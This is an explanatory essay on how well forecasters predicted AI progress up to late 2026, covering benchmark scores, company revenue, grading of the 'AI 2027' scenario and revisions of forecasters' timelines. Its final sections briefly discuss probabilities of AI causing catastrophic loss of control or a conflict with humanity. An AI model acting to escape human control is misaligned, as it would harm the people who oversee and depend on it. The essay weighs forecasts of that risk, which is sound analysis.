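In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with his own predictions and those of superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months.

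| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
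| Employment and GDP | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd made his benchmark forecasts in August 2025, when he joined the LEAP panel, and he was more bullish than most of its members. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI reached about that level more than three years early. For three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too low. His prediction that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

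Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and they aren't independent. A training method that makes models better at problems with checkable answers will raise their scores in both mathematics and programming, so wrong forecasts in the two subjects may reflect the same mistake.

AI's abilities grew faster than most forecasters expected, but its effects on jobs and output stayed as small as they had predicted. If they had known how capable AI would be by late 2026, many would presumably have predicted larger effects. So far, then, a given benchmark score has probably come with smaller economic effects than they assumed.

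### Why benchmark forecasts were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each doubles the score.

Near the top of a benchmark, scores can't keep doubling, so it is better to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer, $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the score. The best FrontierMath score was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The odds therefore multiplied by about 34 in a year. If they had kept growing at that rate for nine more months,

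$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.407}{0.593} \times 34^{0.75} \approx 9.7$$

which gives a score of 91%, close to the real 94%. But o3 itself scored 24%. If we start from there instead, the odds only doubled or so during 2025, and the same method predicts 55% for September 2026. Simple extrapolation would have worked very well or rather badly depending on whether o3 counted as part of the trend.

One group of forecasters did much better than Todd's comparison suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The group was also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but 12.6 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on hacking. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, forecasting 88% when the result was 81%.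 Its biggest mistake was expecting leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, when they reached $30 billion, according to 80,000 Hours.

These forecasters' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were good, as the AI Futures Project notes, but that doesn't show the 2030 date is reliable. A forecaster can know how fast scores are rising without knowing what score, if any, corresponds to human-level AI.

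The forecasters' success on FrontierMath was also partly due to timing. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before o3 gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 beat by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-run questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters, who are known for their accuracy, and experts in the relevant fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat simple algorithms.

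### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents worked on it in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

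Other forecasters missed by less. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The same panel put the chance at 10% by 2027, and Todd gave 7% by December 2027. One miss at those odds doesn't show that the forecasts were bad. The panel disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of its experts giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the result. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

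Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Sceptics of language models relied on the same gap in their arguments, but it turned out to be small in mathematics.

However, this miss doesn't show that every other milestone will arrive decades early. Researchers in the same survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing *every* task by 2042, and expected AI to solve a Millennium problem about twelve years later. But AI solved one while it still couldn't reliably do many ordinary office jobs. The researchers got the order of the milestones wrong as well as the dates, so it is risky to infer the date of one milestone from the early arrival of another.

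### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers and dates. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team tried to make it as plausible as they could at that level of detail. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means it moved half as fast.

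In February 2026, the authors estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, mainly because its starting estimate of the speed-up was too high, as the authors later concluded.

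Lifland and colleagues revised the overall pace to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. Some of the change comes from how they calculated the figure. For the August figure, they dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which AI had done badly. Even in February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%.

To turn a pace $v$ into a date, we can stretch the time since publication:

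$$t_{\text{real}} = t_0 + \frac{t_{\text{scenario}} - t_0}{v}$$

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward were 65% as fast as in the scenario, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the 65% dates were too early because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Using their model, they estimated a transition from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

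A pace of 75% is impressive for a scenario that many people dismissed as absurd. But the grades cover only the period before AI transforms AI research, and getting 2025's revenue right is little evidence about what happens afterwards, which is the most contested part of the scenario. Politics has also differed from the scenario, which had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. That apparently hadn't happened. Naam's objection that agents' real work inside AI companies falls far short of the scenario applies even to the coding forecasts.

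### How the authors changed their minds

The authors never expected events to move as fast as the scenario. When they published it, 80,000 Hours says, they thought a superhuman coder would arrive about a year and a half later than in the story. Their median dates then moved later and came back:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | About 2028 | 2030 |
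| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row is for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder in the other rows.

They moved to later dates largely because they corrected their model, which hadn't accounted for improvements getting harder to find as AI advances. The correction added one to two years. In 2025, other forecasters also moved to later dates, as it became clear that training on mathematics and code hadn't made models good at messier tasks such as booking a flight.

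In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving earlier again. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and the authors had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his mind about what an Automated Coder needs. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that alone saves about

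$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6 \text{ months}$$

so a good part of the change came from his judgment of the target, with no new measurement of how far away it was. By November the authors had moved earlier still, after METR's report on Anthropic.

A consistent forecaster should expect to change their forecast but shouldn't be able to predict in which direction, so a revision isn't a fault in itself. These changes are also smaller than they look. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance in each year around the median, moving the median by two years shifts only ten percentage points of probability.

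The swings in forecast dates are a reason to ignore the exact median, but the forecasters may still have learned something. The AI Futures Project expects another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but says that uncertainty could grow if dates move later, because the probability would spread over more years. Forecasts can also change without new data. In a discussion of the April update, one forecaster first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely at the numbers and decided their views were close to Lifland's on both main milestones (AI Futures Project).

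80,000 Hours thinks public opinion swings too far in both directions and changes more than AI's abilities do. That seems right for 2025, when Epoch AI's capabilities index continued its fast rise while many forecasters grew more pessimistic.

### Predictions that came too early

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* calls this "dead wrong". Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a miss. By August 2026 the site had settled five predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It tracks only 12 of the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't a reliable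 measure of company leaders' accuracy in general.

Amodei was wrong mostly about timing and scope, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Musk's prediction was also wrong, but nobody can yet measure by how much. Todd's rule of thumb fits errors like Amodei's much better than errors like Musk's.

Anthropic has made a larger forecast that can soon be tested. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this forecast sceptically. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI arguably meets this standard in mathematics, but its weak results on open-ended research make it doubtful that it will do so in most disciplines within a few months.

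Optimistic forecasts about AI have been badly wrong before. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016). It took about 40 years. A forecaster who always expects fast progress would have scored very well since early 2025 but very badly in the 1960s, so 18 months of accurate forecasts aren't enough to show that a forecaster's method is sound.

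### What about new paradigms and existential danger?

It is too early to judge most forecasts of a new paradigm. Patel gives even odds of human-like learning by 2032, and Sutskever's range extends to 2045. The closest test so far was the arrival of reasoning models, which were a fairly small change of method. One of them, o3, made a median forecast for the following year obsolete within weeks. This suggests that forecasters can follow a trend reasonably well until the method changes, but it is only one case.

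Forecasts of existential danger are even harder to score. AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, Portfolio reports, and no event in between could show which was closer to the truth. Low probabilities also take a very long time to test. Compare Christiano's September estimate, a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year, with a sceptic's 0.1%. If the year passes safely, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only

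$$\frac{0.999}{0.96} \approx 1.04$$

and if it doesn't, there may be nobody left to keep score.

Accuracy on short-run questions doesn't settle the long-run ones either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the questions whose answers are now known, but superforecasters gave AGI by 2050 less than half the probability that experts did. Individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme tenth.

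Still, AI's faster-than-expected progress on benchmarks is some evidence against the view that existential danger is far off. If AI is better at research mathematics than almost anyone expected, it may also automate AI research sooner, and automated research might find whatever today's systems lack. The results also weaken some arguments that current methods would soon stop producing progress.

How much someone should change their forecast depends on how much more likely these results were if current methods are enough than if they aren't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI can become an existential danger without a human breakthrough, and thinks such fast benchmark progress is 1.5 times as likely if that is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, so the probability rises to 39%. The factor should be modest, because someone who thinks a breakthrough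 is necessary can also expect rapid gains on problems that software can check. Benchmarks rarely test whether an AI can keep learning for months or beat opponents who adapt to it.

The best evidence on whether such gains carry over to other abilities is an optimistic forecast that failed. 80,000 Hours says that in early 2025 many people in the industry hoped models trained to reason about mathematics and code would become good at everything else too. The models' scores on checkable problems rose enormously, but they didn't gain the wider ability. Agents did get better at practical tasks in 2026, which 80,000 Hours attributes to companies training them on such tasks directly. Direct training may be enough for much office work, but nobody can train an AI for a conflict with humanity in the same way.
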